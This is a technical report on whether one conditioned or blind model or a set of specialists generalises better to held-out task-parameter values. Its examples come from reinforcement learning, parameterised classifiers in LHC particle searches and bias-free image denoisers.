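# Generalisation to held-out parameter values: one unified model or separate specialists

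## The two designs and how they are compared

Many problems in machine learning come as families of closely related tasks. A physicist searching for a new particle of unknown mass needs a slightly different classifier for each candidate mass. Similarly, photographs differ in how noisy they are, robots walk on floors of different friction, and a computer network faces several kinds of attack. The task parameter is the quantity or category that distinguishes the tasks in a family. Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, calls it the context. Engineers also use "parameters" for the numbers a neural network learns in training, so this report calls those numbers weights.

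Two designs can cover a family of tasks that vary with a parameter. One is a set of specialists, each trained at a single value of the parameter. The other is a unified model, trained on data from several values. The choice matters most at held-out values, for which the model saw no training data. Such values are unavoidable in practice because nobody can simulate every mass or collect data on every floor. At a held-out value, someone with a set of specialists has to use one trained on a different task. A unified model can handle the new value directly if it has learned how the task changes with the parameter, but the design doesn't guarantee that it has.

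### Conditioned and blind models

A unified model can be either conditioned on the parameter value or blind to it. A specialist computes f(x) from its data x, while a conditioned model computes f(x, θ), with θ set by the user to the value of interest. A blind model trains on the same mixture of data as a conditioned one but never receives θ. The clearest early example of a conditioned model is the classifier for particles of unknown mass in *Parameterized Machine Learning for High-Energy Physics* (Baldi, Cranmer and colleagues, 2016).

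*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) considers tasks that share the same situations but call for different actions. In its smallest example, an action leads to a reward of 10 at one parameter value and only 1 at another, although the agent sees the same situation both times. An agent that isn't given the parameter value has to act the same way in both cases, so it goes wrong in at least one. The paper sketches a proof that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best at every value is guaranteed to exist only if the policy receives the value.

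How much a blind model loses depends on the family. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that must reach a goal region whose position varies. If the possible regions overlap, a blind agent can go to the overlap and lose very little. If they are separate, it has to visit them one after another, and the loss can grow without limit.

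The argument also assumes that the inputs carry no information about the parameter, but they often do. A model can estimate the noise level of a grainy photograph from the image itself. A robot can infer friction from its last few steps, as *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses. Even receiving the true value does not reliably help. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) trained simulated four-legged robots with different torso masses, and the agent that received the mass did much worse than agents that inferred the dynamics from past movements.

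### Interpolation, extrapolation and recombination

With one ordered parameter, such as mass, testing inside the training range is interpolation and testing outside it is extrapolation. The two deserve separate scores, as in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), a proposal for standard tests of scientific models. There, a model trains at three parameter values, then gets one score for a new value between them and another for a value beyond them.

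Families with two or more parameters also allow recombination, which means testing on a new combination of values that each appeared separately in training. In an example from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The agent has trained with friction 0.5 and with gravity 0.5, but never with both together. This combination lies outside the convex hull of the training values, the smallest convex region that contains them all, which here is a triangle with (friction, gravity) corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). The survey, however, describes such combinations as lying inside the hull.

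The slip matters because recombination can require more than filling a gap. Suppose some outcome depends on friction f and gravity g. The rules f × g and f + g − 1 give identical results everywhere in the training data, where f = 1 or g = 1. At (0.5, 0.5), the first rule gives 0.25 and the second gives 0. More data along the two training lines would not help choose between the rules.

Kinds of attack have no order. A flood of junk traffic, for example, does not lie between a password-guessing campaign and a data theft. Kirk and colleagues note that the hull of an unordered factor contains only the values seen in training, so every held-out category is outside it. Conditioning also has a practical difficulty here. Designers usually give each category its own input, set to 1 for the category at hand and 0 otherwise. The input for a held-out category stays at 0 throughout training, so the weights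 attached to it carry no information about that category. A designer can replace the labels with measured properties such as packets per second or connection length. Those are ordered, so a new attack has a position among the old ones, but the designer is guessing that these are the properties that matter.

Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered parameter to be the easiest test, followed by new combinations of familiar categories, then extrapolation along an ordered parameter, and finally entirely unseen categories, the hardest. This ranking is a judgement about typical cases, and individual families may well differ from it.

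### What to compare the unified model with

Suppose a unified model trains without the value v and then meets test data at v. Its raw error says little, since some tasks are harder than others for any model. Four reference models make the number readable:

- The target-trained specialist trains at v itself, and shows roughly what was attainable with data from v.
- The nearest specialist is the existing one whose training value lies closest to v. A user without a unified model would probably reach for it first.
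- An average of the neighbouring specialists' outputs costs almost nothing extra. A unified model that cannot beat it has added little.
- A blind model trained on the same data shows how much of a conditioned model's success comes from receiving θ, and how much from varied training data alone.

Training the unified model once more with v included is also useful. Any improvement shows how much holding v out had reduced performance. If the unified model still performs worse than the target-trained specialist, the remaining gap is due to negative transfer, meaning that training the shared model on other tasks has reduced its performance on this one.

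The target-trained specialist is a reference and should not be treated as the best possible result. Benjamins and colleagues use agents trained at single values to stand in for an unknown optimum. They note that this estimate is uncertain because a specialist may not reach the best achievable performance and because the estimate depends on how many parameter values have a specialist. When the parameter values are unordered categories, the nearest specialist and the neighbours' average are no longer meaningful, but an average over all existing specialists can replace them.

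### Leave-one-out tests and the full table

A result from a single held-out value may not be representative. A leave-one-out test trains on all values or categories but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran such tests on image classifiers in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. One of their datasets contains handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. An ordinary blind model scored between 98.9 and 99.1 per cent at the four interior angles, but only 95.6 per cent at 0 degrees and 96.7 per cent at 75 degrees. Leaving out an end value tests extrapolation, so the reported average of 98.0 per cent combines interpolation and extrapolation. Six angles are also a small sample from which to generalise. On a dataset of four image styles, which have no ends, accuracy ranged from 78.0 to 97.8 per cent depending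 on the style left out.

The test is valid only if data from the held-out value, v, is not used in any decision about training. Engineers choose settings such as the learning rate by trying several and keeping the best. If they compare them on data from v, information about v leaks into training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe two ways to avoid this. One is to pick the settings that do best on reserved data from the training values. The other is to run a second leave-one-out test within the training values and pick the settings that do best in that test. They also report results with settings chosen on the held-out data, limited to 20 tries per algorithm, but say they do not consider this a valid benchmark.

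For a fuller comparison, researchers can train a specialist at each parameter value, test each one at every value, and put the errors in a table with training values as rows and test values as columns. The diagonal shows the errors of specialists trained at the test value, and the other cells show the errors of specialists trained at a different value. Unified models are added as extra rows.

Fourel, Devianne and colleagues (2026) published such a table in *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials*, for networks that predict how concrete deforms. Specialists trained on concrete with 20 per cent stone by volume had errors of 3.07 to 4.43 per cent on concrete with 40 per cent stone. Specialists trained at 40 per cent had errors below 1.5 per cent when tested at 20 per cent. The distance between the two values is the same in both directions, so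 distance alone does not predict how well a specialist generalises. The unified model had errors of 0.52 to 0.98 per cent across the four materials in the table, but it had trained on all of them, so its results are evidence about sharing one model across materials and not about generalisation to held-out values. The specialists' errors of about 1 per cent on the materials they trained on are not a limit on their accuracy, because Fourel and colleagues stopped training once a model reached 1 per cent.

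For unordered categories, the table can show which ones behave as neighbours, but only after the models have been tested. *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (2026) compares networks trained on simulations of the early universe produced by different programs. Networks trained on one dataset had a mean squared error of 0.03 on a second dataset not used in their training, compared with 0.17 and 0.20 on two others. The paper offers no firm explanation for the difference.

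### Recovered gain

Errors at different held-out values often come in different sizes or units. Recovered gain puts them on a common scale. It is the unified model's improvement over a stated baseline, divided by the target-trained specialist's improvement over the same baseline:

recovered gain = (E_baseline − E_unified) / (E_baseline − E_target)

Each E is an error on test data from v. A result of 1 means the unified model matched the target-trained specialist, and 0 means it matched the baseline. A result above 1 means it beat the specialist, and one below 0 means it did worse than the baseline. Research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones uses a ratio of the same form, which *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines as performance gap recovery.

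The end points of the scale differ from paper to paper. Wu, Yu and Yang (2026), in *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*, set 0 at a weighted average of similar past cases and 1 at a specialist built for the system. Their single forecasting model reached about specialist level on Wikipedia page views without training on any web data, although each query included five worked examples from the new system. Prasanna and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, set 0 at random actions and 1 at an expert trained at the test value, or at the nearest value with an expert where none exists. Ndir and colleagues also set 0 at random actions, but set 1 at an agent trained only at the default value. A score above 1 on their scale therefore means beating a specialist trained at a different value, and doesn't show how much better a specialist trained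 at the test value would have done.

Some papers avoid ratios. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studies models that score text by human preference, reports the difference from a model trained on the target domain, which averages 5.45 points for the best method. When the baseline is nearly as good as the specialist, recovered gain becomes unstable because its denominator is close to zero, while the difference remains stable.

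### A worked example

A small numerical example illustrates all of this, with 2θ as the quantity to estimate. There are 10 observations at each of θ = 1, 2, 3 and 5, each equal to 2θ plus random noise of variance 1. The value θ = 4, where the true answer is 8, is held out. A specialist is the mean of the 10 observations at its own value of θ, the blind model is the mean of all 40, and the conditioned model is a least-squares straight line fitted to all 40. Expected squared error is the square of the bias (the average error) plus the variance due to noise.

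| Model tested at θ = 4 | Average output | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-trained specialist | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Specialist at θ = 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Specialist at θ = 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Average of those two | 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Blind model (pooled mean) | 5.5 | 6.25 | 0.025 | 6.28 |
| Straight-line fit | 8 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

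The target-trained specialist takes the mean of 10 observations, which has variance 1/10 = 0.1. The specialists at 3 and 5 have the same variance, but on average the first is 2 too low and the second is 2 too high. Averaging them cancels these errors and halves the variance to (0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.05. The pooled mean has a variance of 1/40, but its expected value is (2 + 4 + 6 + 10)/4 = 5.5, which is 2.5 too low.

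For the line, the variance at θ is 1/40 + (θ − 2.75)²/87.5, where 2.75 is the mean training value. The 87.5 is the sum of the squared distances from that mean over all 40 observations, which is 10 × (1.75² + 0.75² + 0.25² + 2.25²). At θ = 4, the variance is 0.025 + 0.018 = 0.043.

With the nearest specialist as baseline, the line's recovered gain is (4.1 − 0.043)/(4.1 − 0.1), or 1.01, and the blind model's is −0.54. The line has a lower error than the target-trained specialist because it uses 40 observations rather than 10. A specialist with 40 observations at θ = 4 would have an error of 0.025, lower than the line's. The choice of baseline can also make the measure misleading. With the neighbours' average as baseline, the line scores −0.14, although it has a lower error than both the baseline and the target-trained specialist. This happens because the baseline already has a lower error than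 the target-trained specialist, which makes the denominator negative.

The line does well because the true relationship is linear. If it were θ² instead, the line would overshoot by about 1.43 at θ = 4 and have an error of 2.08, while the neighbours' average would overshoot by 1 and have an error of 1.05. Interpolation limits the error that assuming the wrong shape can cause, but does not eliminate it.

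That protection disappears beyond the training range. If the true value continues to follow 2θ, it equals 16 at θ = 8. The original line has no bias there and a variance of 0.025 + 5.25²/87.5 = 0.34. The nearest original specialist, at θ = 5, predicts 10 on average, so its error is 6² + 0.1 = 36.1. If the true value instead stays at 10 beyond θ = 5, the line still predicts 16 on average and has an error of 36 + 0.34, or about 36.3, while the nearest specialist has an error of 0.1.

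All 40 training observations are the same in both cases, since the two truths differ only where there are no data. Neither a better fitting method nor a leave-one-out test on the existing values could distinguish the two truths. A single observation at θ = 8 almost certainly would, because 16 and 10 are six noise standard deviations apart.

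## Searching for a particle of unknown mass

Colliders such as the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produce new heavy particles rarely, if at all, and physicists expect most of these particles to decay almost at once, so they search for the decay products. Known processes often leave the same products, so physicists train a classifier on simulated collisions to separate events that contain the new particle (the signal) from all other events (the background). They then check whether more events get high scores than known processes would produce.

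In the main example of Baldi and colleagues, a hypothetical particle X decays into a top quark and its antiparticle. Ordinary collisions, which form the background, also make such pairs, with the same final products. The mass reconstructed from the energies and directions of these products clusters around the mass of X in signal events, but spreads over a wide range in background events. The best way to tell signal from background therefore depends on the mass of X, which is unknown.

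Before 2016, some physicists trained one network at an intermediate mass and used it at every mass. Others trained a separate specialist at each simulated mass. These specialists do worse between the simulated masses, and their results jump wherever the user switches from one network to the next.

### The mass as an extra input

Baldi and colleagues replaced the separate models with a single conditioned model, f(x, θ), which they called a parameterised neural network. The input x holds the measured features of an event, and θ is the mass, supplied as one more number after them. For a signal event, θ is the mass used in the simulation. Background events have no such mass, so each gets a value drawn at random from the distribution of signal masses.

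Because this random assignment gives θ the same distribution in both classes, the network can't classify events from θ alone. If every background event had θ = 0, the network could separate the classes in training without learning anything about collisions. At any one value of θ, the training data contain signal of that mass and a random sample of all the background, so the network learns the same task as a specialist. During a search, the physicist sets θ to the mass under test for every event, so each event has a different score for each candidate mass.

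The first experiment used a toy problem with one feature x. Background was uniform, and signal came from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean θ and width 0.25. The network trained at θ = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With equal numbers of signal and background events, the ideal output is

s(x − θ) / (s(x − θ) + b),

where s is the Gaussian density and b the constant background density. A change in θ slides this curve along the axis and leaves its shape alone. The trained network behaved in this way at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, where it had no training data, and it classified as accurately there as at the training values.

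The second experiment used simulated collisions, with the reconstructed mass as the only feature and about 100,000 examples per mass. The conditioned network trained at 500, 1000, 1250 and 1500 GeV (GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass; a top quark is about 173 GeV). At the held-out value of 750 GeV, it matched a specialist trained at that mass, as measured by the share of signal events kept (signal efficiency) at each share of background events kept (background efficiency).

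The third experiment was closer to a real search. Its 21 low-level features described the measured particles, and five further features combined them into masses. The networks had five hidden layers of 500 units each. At 1000 GeV, Baldi and colleagues compared four of them:

- a specialist trained at 1000 GeV
- a conditioned network trained at 500, 750, 1000, 1250 and 1500 GeV
- a conditioned network trained at the same masses except 1000 GeV
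- a blind network trained at all five masses.

The first three performed equally well and the blind network did worse. Leaving out the five combined features made no visible difference.

The training set sizes are reported ambiguously. Baldi and colleagues give 7 million training examples, half of them background, for the conditioned network and 7 million for the specialist, but also say they used about the same number of examples per mass in each case. *Deep Learning From Four Vectors* (2022), a later account of the experiment, repeats both statements. They are consistent if the second means that each training set was split evenly among its masses. In that case, the specialist had about 3.5 million signal events at 1000 GeV, the conditioned network trained on all five masses had about 700,000, and the conditioned network that had to interpolate to that mass had none. Matching the specialist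 under those conditions is a good result for the conditioned design, though with millions of examples the specialist may have had far more data than it needed.

### How much was at stake at 1000 GeV

The simulated collisions became a public dataset called HEPMASS. Anzalone, Diotalevi and Bonacorsi (2022) used it to study such networks more closely in *Improving Parametric Neural Networks for High-Energy Physics (and Beyond)*. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a random signal event scores higher than a random background event. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows the AUC, in per cent, for models each trained on data at every mass.

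| Design | 500 GeV | 750 GeV | 1000 GeV | 1250 GeV | 1500 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 68.55 | 89.37 | 96.38 | 98.07 | 98.69 |
| Specialists | 77.35 | 92.59 | 97.42 | 98.89 | 99.45 |
| Conditioned model | 76.78 | 92.56 | 97.46 | 98.92 | 99.46 |

The blind model is about nine points behind the specialist at 500 GeV but only one point behind at 1000 GeV, the mass that Baldi and colleagues chose for their hardest test. A model that ignores the mass can therefore nearly match the specialist there, as long as its training data include examples at 1000 GeV. The conditioned model comes within 0.6 points of the specialists at every mass, so there is little sign of negative transfer.

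Anzalone and colleagues considered HEPMASS too easy to show much difference between good designs. Real searches also tend to have more simulated events at some masses than at others. The team therefore made a harder version, HEPMASS-IMB, by keeping all the background events and discarding most of the signal events. It has 350,000 signal events at 500 GeV, 140,000 at 750 GeV, 35,000 at 1000 GeV, 7,000 at 1250 GeV and 2,000 at 1500 GeV. The test data stayed the same.

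When every mass was in the training set, the conditioned model did best at 1500 GeV, where signal events were scarce. Its AUC was 99.35 per cent, against 98.93 for the specialist and 94.06 for the blind model. The specialist had 2,000 signal events to learn from, while the conditioned model could also use what it had learned at lower masses. These gaps are small, and Anzalone and colleagues fixed the random seed, so differences of a few hundredths of a point elsewhere in their results do not reliably rank the models.

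### Hard masses and misleading tests

On the original dataset, Anzalone and colleagues also trained the conditioned model leaving out one mass at a time. It had far more trouble with 500 GeV than with any other mass. The features explain this better than extrapolation does, since the model also had to extrapolate to 1500 GeV, at the other end of the range, and had much less difficulty there. At 500 GeV, signal and background overlap almost completely in many features, and even the specialist reaches only 77.35 per cent. At higher masses the signal moves away from the background, and a rule learned at one high mass works fairly well at another.

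Training on a single mass and testing on the others gave the same result. The mean AUC fell by more than 30 per cent when the only training mass was 500 GeV, but by at most 8 per cent when it was any of the other four. A model trained on all five masses averages about 93 per cent, so the larger loss leaves roughly 65 per cent or less, not far above guessing. Distance in mass cannot explain this, since 1500 GeV is as far from the other masses as 500 GeV is. The test mainly measures how similar the tasks are. It provides little evidence about conditioning, because the model cannot learn the effect of changing θ from a training signal with only one mass.

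A model can pass a test with one missing mass because the neighbouring tasks happen to be similar, and then fail at another mass. Anzalone and colleagues recommend leaving out about half the masses. For six masses numbered 0 to 5, they suggest leaving out either 0, 2 and 4, or 1 and 3. The first choice leaves out mass 0, which is at the end of the range, so it also tests extrapolation.

### When the mass gives away the label

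The rule for assigning masses to background events matters a great deal. Some analyses draw these masses evenly from the whole range instead of from the simulated signal masses. The parameter input then leaks the label, because signal events carry only a few exact values, such as 500 or 750, and an event with θ = 812 can only be background. A flexible network can learn to recognise the exact signal masses and classify everything else as background.

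This shortcut fails in use because all events receive the same θ, so θ can no longer separate them. Interpolation suffers most, because every training example with a θ near the held-out value was background, so the network may give low scores to real signal there. Anzalone and colleagues saw this in a network that could barely interpolate after training at 500 and 1500 GeV with evenly spread background masses and no regularisation (methods that discourage a network from memorising its training data). When they trained such a network on all the masses, it classified both the training and validation data almost perfectly. A validation set with the same background masses contains the same leak, so it cannot reveal the problem.

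Their remedy was to regularise the network and use larger training batches. They switched off a random 25 per cent of units at each training step (dropout) and penalised large weights. For validation, they always drew the background masses from the exact signal masses, regardless of how they assigned them in training. Regularisation didn't remove the whole drop in performance in every case. On the original dataset, spreading the masses evenly lowered the conditioned model's AUC at 500 GeV from 76.78 to 70.95 per cent. On HEPMASS-IMB, however, some of their models did equally well with either way of assigning the masses.

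Random masses avoid the leak, but Aguilar-Saavedra and Rodríguez-Benítez (2025) argue in *Mass-unspecific classifiers for mass-dependent searches* that they have another drawback. They simulated the search for a heavy quark with a mass between 1 and 6.4 TeV (1 TeV is 1000 GeV). Under random assignment, many background events labelled 6 TeV have the much lower energies typical of 1 TeV. The network therefore trains mostly on these easy cases and on few background events that resemble a 6 TeV signal.

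They dropped the label and instead gave the classifier each event's reconstructed mass, for both signal and background. They also trained it on equal amounts of data from each part of the mass range. With thresholds that kept 1 per cent of the background, this classifier kept 1.7 times as much signal as a parameterised network at 6 TeV and a similar amount at 1 TeV. It also matched classifiers trained only on events near the mass in question. Some of the gain came from the balanced data, since a parameterised network trained on a balanced sample improved greatly at 6 TeV, though it became worse at 1 TeV.

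In the terms used here, Aguilar-Saavedra and Rodríguez-Benítez's classifier is a blind model whose inputs contain a good estimate of the parameter. Baldi and colleagues' blind network could also take the reconstructed mass as an input, yet it did worse than their conditioned one. The results probably differ because Aguilar-Saavedra and Rodríguez-Benítez tested only on events with a reconstructed mass in a narrow band around the mass being tested. Without that band, a blind model gives a high score to a background event that looks like a 500 GeV particle, even when the search is for one of 1000 GeV. The band removes such events, so it partly substitutes for the θ input of a conditioned model. Both masses they tested were in the training data, so their result does not cover held-out values.

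### Letting the mass rescale the features

Appending θ to the inputs is a weak form of conditioning. The first layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs, so θ can only add the same amount to a given sum for every event at that mass. Later layers can build more complicated effects out of this, but they have to learn to do so. Anzalone and colleagues proposed a layer that both scales and shifts:

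z = h ⊙ s(θ) + b(θ), with s(θ) = W₁θ and b(θ) = W₂θ.

Here h is the list of numbers from the previous layer, ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. The scale s(θ) changes how strongly each feature counts at a given mass, and b(θ) adds an offset. The network takes masses in TeV, so 500 GeV becomes 0.5. Suppose one feature has the value 3, a scale weight of 2 and a shift weight of −1. At 500 GeV the layer outputs 3 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, and at 1500 GeV it outputs 3 × 3 − 1.5 = 7.5. A shift alone would change the result by only 1. The full network has four of these layers, one after each hidden layer, so the mass can affect every stage.

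To test interpolation, they trained on HEPMASS-IMB with signal at only 500 and 1500 GeV, which left 2,000 signal events at 1500 GeV. The table compares the unified model's AUC (in per cent) at each of the three held-out masses with that of a specialist trained on the HEPMASS-IMB data at that mass.

| Model | 750 GeV | 1000 GeV | 1250 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-trained specialists | 92.28 | 96.98 | 98.44 |
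| Conditioned, mass appended to the inputs | 76.66 | 93.93 | 97.92 |
| Conditioned, scale-and-shift layers | 88.79 | 96.39 | 98.44 |

The simpler network, which appends the mass to its inputs, left a gap of almost 16 points at 750 GeV, the held-out mass where signal and background are hardest to separate. The scale-and-shift network cut the gap to 3.5 points. With the simpler network as the baseline, the scale-and-shift network's recovered gain is 0.78 at 750 GeV, 0.81 at 1000 GeV and 1.00 at 1250 GeV.

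The perfect score at 1250 GeV is partly due to a weak reference, a specialist trained on only 7,000 signal events. The specialist trained on the full dataset reached 98.89 per cent, and against it the recovered gain drops to 0.54. Showing the scale-and-shift network each mass equally often in training did not help, and lowered its AUC at 750 GeV to 84.68 per cent.

### How current LHC searches check their networks

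ATLAS and CMS, the two general-purpose experiments at the LHC, used parameterised networks in several searches published in 2025 and 2026, but checked the networks in quite different ways.

The CMS Collaboration ran a leave-one-out test in *Search for the nonresonant and resonant production of a Higgs boson* (2025), a search for new particles that decay into photons and tau leptons. For every simulated mass inside the range, they trained a network without that mass and compared it with one trained on all the masses. At a background efficiency of 1 per cent, the signal efficiency changed by less than 1 per cent in all but three tests, and by less than 2 per cent in those three. To prevent label leakage, they gave each background event in a batch the mass of a random signal event.

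This is good evidence that holding out an interior mass reduced performance very little in that search. It doesn't cover the ends of the range, and the comparison could not detect negative transfer because the reference was another conditioned network.

Other searches also compare the network with specialists, but only at masses the network trained on. The specialists are usually boosted decision trees, classifiers that add up many small decision trees. In *Search for a new scalar resonance decaying to a Higgs boson* (2025), CMS physicists trained such trees at a few representative masses. Given the same inputs as the network, the trees performed slightly worse, but within about 5 per cent. In *Search for pair production of additional neutral scalars* (2026), a search for particles that could make up dark matter, CMS physicists found that one network's performance was consistent with that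 of separate trees for each simulated pair of masses. Because the trees are a different kind of model, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of sharing one model across masses.

To search at a mass they haven't simulated, physicists need a good classifier and a prediction of how many signal events would fall in each range of its scores. They can rescore the real data and the simulated background with any θ, but they have simulated signal only at certain masses, so they have to interpolate the signal prediction separately. A check of that interpolation is easy to mistake for a check of the network.

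The dark-matter search compared predicted score distributions with simulated ones for signal at mass pairs used in neither the network's training nor the interpolation. They agreed within statistical uncertainty. Erratic scores at these held-out masses would probably have caused a disagreement. The test doesn't show whether a specialist trained at those masses would have separated signal from background better.

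*Search for a resonance decaying into a scalar particle* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) covers a wider grid, in which two unknown masses vary at once. The collaboration trained its networks on all 160 simulated mass pairs and applied them to 360. A specialist for every pair would have needed 200 further sets of simulated events. The collaboration removed simulated pairs one at a time only to test its interpolation of the expected number of signal events, not to test the networks. From that test it assigned uncertainties of 4 and 5 per cent for the two data-taking periods.

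Some CMS searches have changed how they use the mass input. *Search for a narrow resonance* (2026), which looked for particles of 10 to 70 GeV decaying into two photons, gave each background event the simulated mass closest to its reconstructed mass. When applying the network, it replaced θ with the reconstructed mass itself. This resembles the approach of Aguilar-Saavedra and Rodríguez-Benítez and works best when the detector measures the mass precisely, as it does for photon pairs.

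Other physicists have been more cautious about intermediate masses. In *Search for charged Higgs bosons decaying into top and bottom quarks* (2025), CMS physicists concluded that interpolation could not fully capture how the signal features change with mass, and they gave results only at specific masses. *Big Dipper, Help Me Find A Way* (2026), a simulation study that estimates the mass of a new particle from the spectrum of top-quark pairs, tested its method at held-out masses of 650 and 870 GeV and found signs of bias from the coarse spacing of the training masses. ATLAS physicists still trained several networks to cover the wide range of possible signals in *Search for Higgs boson production in association with another Higgs* (2026).

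## Removing image noise of unseen strength

Denoising means estimating a clean picture from a grainy one. Researchers usually study it with artificial noise:

y = x + n,

where x is the clean image, n the noise and y the image that the network receives. The noise in each pixel is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which is the task parameter. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so σ = 5 is a faint grain and σ = 200 buries most of the picture. A noisy photograph gives away its σ fairly well, for example through the variation in areas that should be smooth.

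### Three designs that perform alike within the training range

Apart from mixing two networks' weights, there are three ways to cover many noise levels: train a specialist for each level σ, train one blind network on a whole range without giving it σ, or train one conditioned network that receives σ as an input. DnCNN, a 20-layer network that many papers use as a benchmark, has both specialist and blind versions. FFDNet is conditioned and receives σ as an extra image, the noise map, in which every pixel has the value σ.

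The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel. Higher is better, and halving the squared error adds 3 dB. An untouched noisy image has an MSE of σ², so it scores 34.2 dB at σ = 5, 14.2 dB at σ = 50 and 2.1 dB at σ = 200. A denoiser that scores below these values has made the image worse.

Within the training range, the choice of design hardly matters. *CDLNet* (Janjušević, Khalilian-Gourtani and Wang, 2021) lists results on 68 test photographs. At σ = 25, the DnCNN specialist scores 29.22 dB, while the blind DnCNN and a retrained FFDNet, both trained on σ from 0 to 55, score 29.15 and 29.13 dB. Giving a network σ adds little because it can estimate σ from the image. *Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Deep Denoiser Prior* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that removing the noise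 map from DRUNet, its conditioned network, lowered the score by less than 0.1 dB.

These networks are trained with the noise strength σ drawn at random from a continuous range, so testing them at a new value within that range is not much of a test of generalisation. The held-out values of interest lie outside the range.

### Why ordinary networks fail beyond the range

The blind DnCNN trained on noise up to σ = 55 scores 26.22 dB at σ = 50 but only 18.74 dB at σ = 75, so its squared error is more than five times as large at the higher noise level.

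Part of the reason is the constants that an ordinary network adds at each layer. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a learned constant (a bias) to each, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Janjušević and colleagues point out that a negative bias followed by a ReLU acts as a threshold. With a bias of −40, for example, only sums above 40 get through. If the noise in a sum has a standard deviation of 20, noise alone exceeds this threshold about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent if the standard deviation is 50. A threshold that suits weak noise therefore lets through much of the strong noise.

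Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect of these constants on whole networks. For any given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once that pattern is fixed, only multiplications by weights and additions of constants remain, and they combine into

f(y) = A_y y + b_y.

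The matrix A_y makes each output pixel a weighted sum of input pixels, and the net bias b_y adds the total contribution of the constants. Both carry the subscript y because different images can switch on different ReLUs.

Mohan and colleagues trained DnCNN on noise levels (σ) up to 30, 55 or 100 and tested each network at levels up to 100. Within its training range, each network had a small net bias, and the linear term did most of the denoising. Beyond that range, the net bias grew sharply, and the networks removed much less noise than the images contained. Three other architectures behaved the same way.

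This growth could have been a symptom of the failure rather than its cause, so the team retrained all four architectures without additive constants. After training on σ from 0 to 10, the ordinary DnCNN did badly on an image with σ = 90, while the version without constants performed about as well as the best denoisers of the time. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the constants prevent generalisation and that removing them allows it. They add that their observations don't fully explain why the network without constants generalises so well.

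### What follows from removing the constants

A ReLU network without additive constants has an exact property: for any α above 0,

f(αy) = αf(y).

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The first layer multiplies the image y by a weight matrix W₁, and W₁(αy) = αW₁y. The ReLU gives max(0, αz), which equals α max(0, z) because multiplying by a positive α doesn't change the sign of z. The next layer therefore receives α times the input it would receive for y, and the same argument applies at every layer, so the output is also multiplied by α.

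A single constant is enough to stop the output from scaling with the input. With a bias of −2, an input of 3 gives max(0, 3 − 2) = 1. Four times that input gives max(0, 12 − 2) = 10 instead of 4.

Other common components break exact scaling too. Layer normalisation, for example, divides a layer's values by their spread, so its output stays the same when the input is scaled up. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, measured how far a network without additive constants departed from exact scaling. The relative error was below 0.0001, but adding a single layer normalisation raised it to about 0.9.

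To see what the property guarantees, take an image with σ = 200 and set α = 1/4. Then f(y) = 4f(y/4), and

f(y) − x = 4 [f(y/4) − x/4].

The image y/4 has noise of standard deviation 50, but its clean content x/4 has a quarter of the original contrast. The squared error at σ = 200 is therefore exactly 16 times the squared error on a quarter-contrast image at σ = 50. A network trained up to σ = 50 was trained on noise of that strength, so the constants are no longer a problem, and the error depends on how well the network handles low-contrast images.

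Scaling the image scales signal and noise together, so it can't restore detail that the noise has hidden. The property also doesn't guarantee that a network denoises well, since the function f(y) = y has it and removes no noise.

Good results far outside the training range therefore also depend on what the network has learned about images. Mohan and colleagues argue that a rescaled image is still an image, so a denoiser should treat it as one. Photographs also contain many faint regions, such as skies and plain walls, which probably train a network to handle low contrast.

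They also found that, as σ rises, their networks average over larger areas and keep fewer independent image patterns. The effective number of patterns kept falls roughly as 1/σ. The total squared size of the noise left in the output is about σ² times that number, so it grows roughly in proportion to σ. Doubling σ therefore lowers the output's signal-to-noise ratio by about 3 dB, compared with 6 dB for the noisy image. The networks behaved this way even when trained only up to σ = 10, although the scaling property alone does not imply it.

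### Rescaling the image for a specialist

The same arithmetic lets a specialist trained at σ = 50 clean an image with σ = 200. The image is multiplied by 0.25, denoised, and then multiplied by 4. A pixel with a true value of 120 and noise of +180 has a recorded value of 300. The first step reduces this to 75, of which 30 is signal and 45 is noise. Zhang and colleagues used this method to include DnCNN and IRCNN in a test at σ = 200, since neither can take a new σ as input. IRCNN is a set of 25 small networks, each trained for a band of noise levels two units wide.

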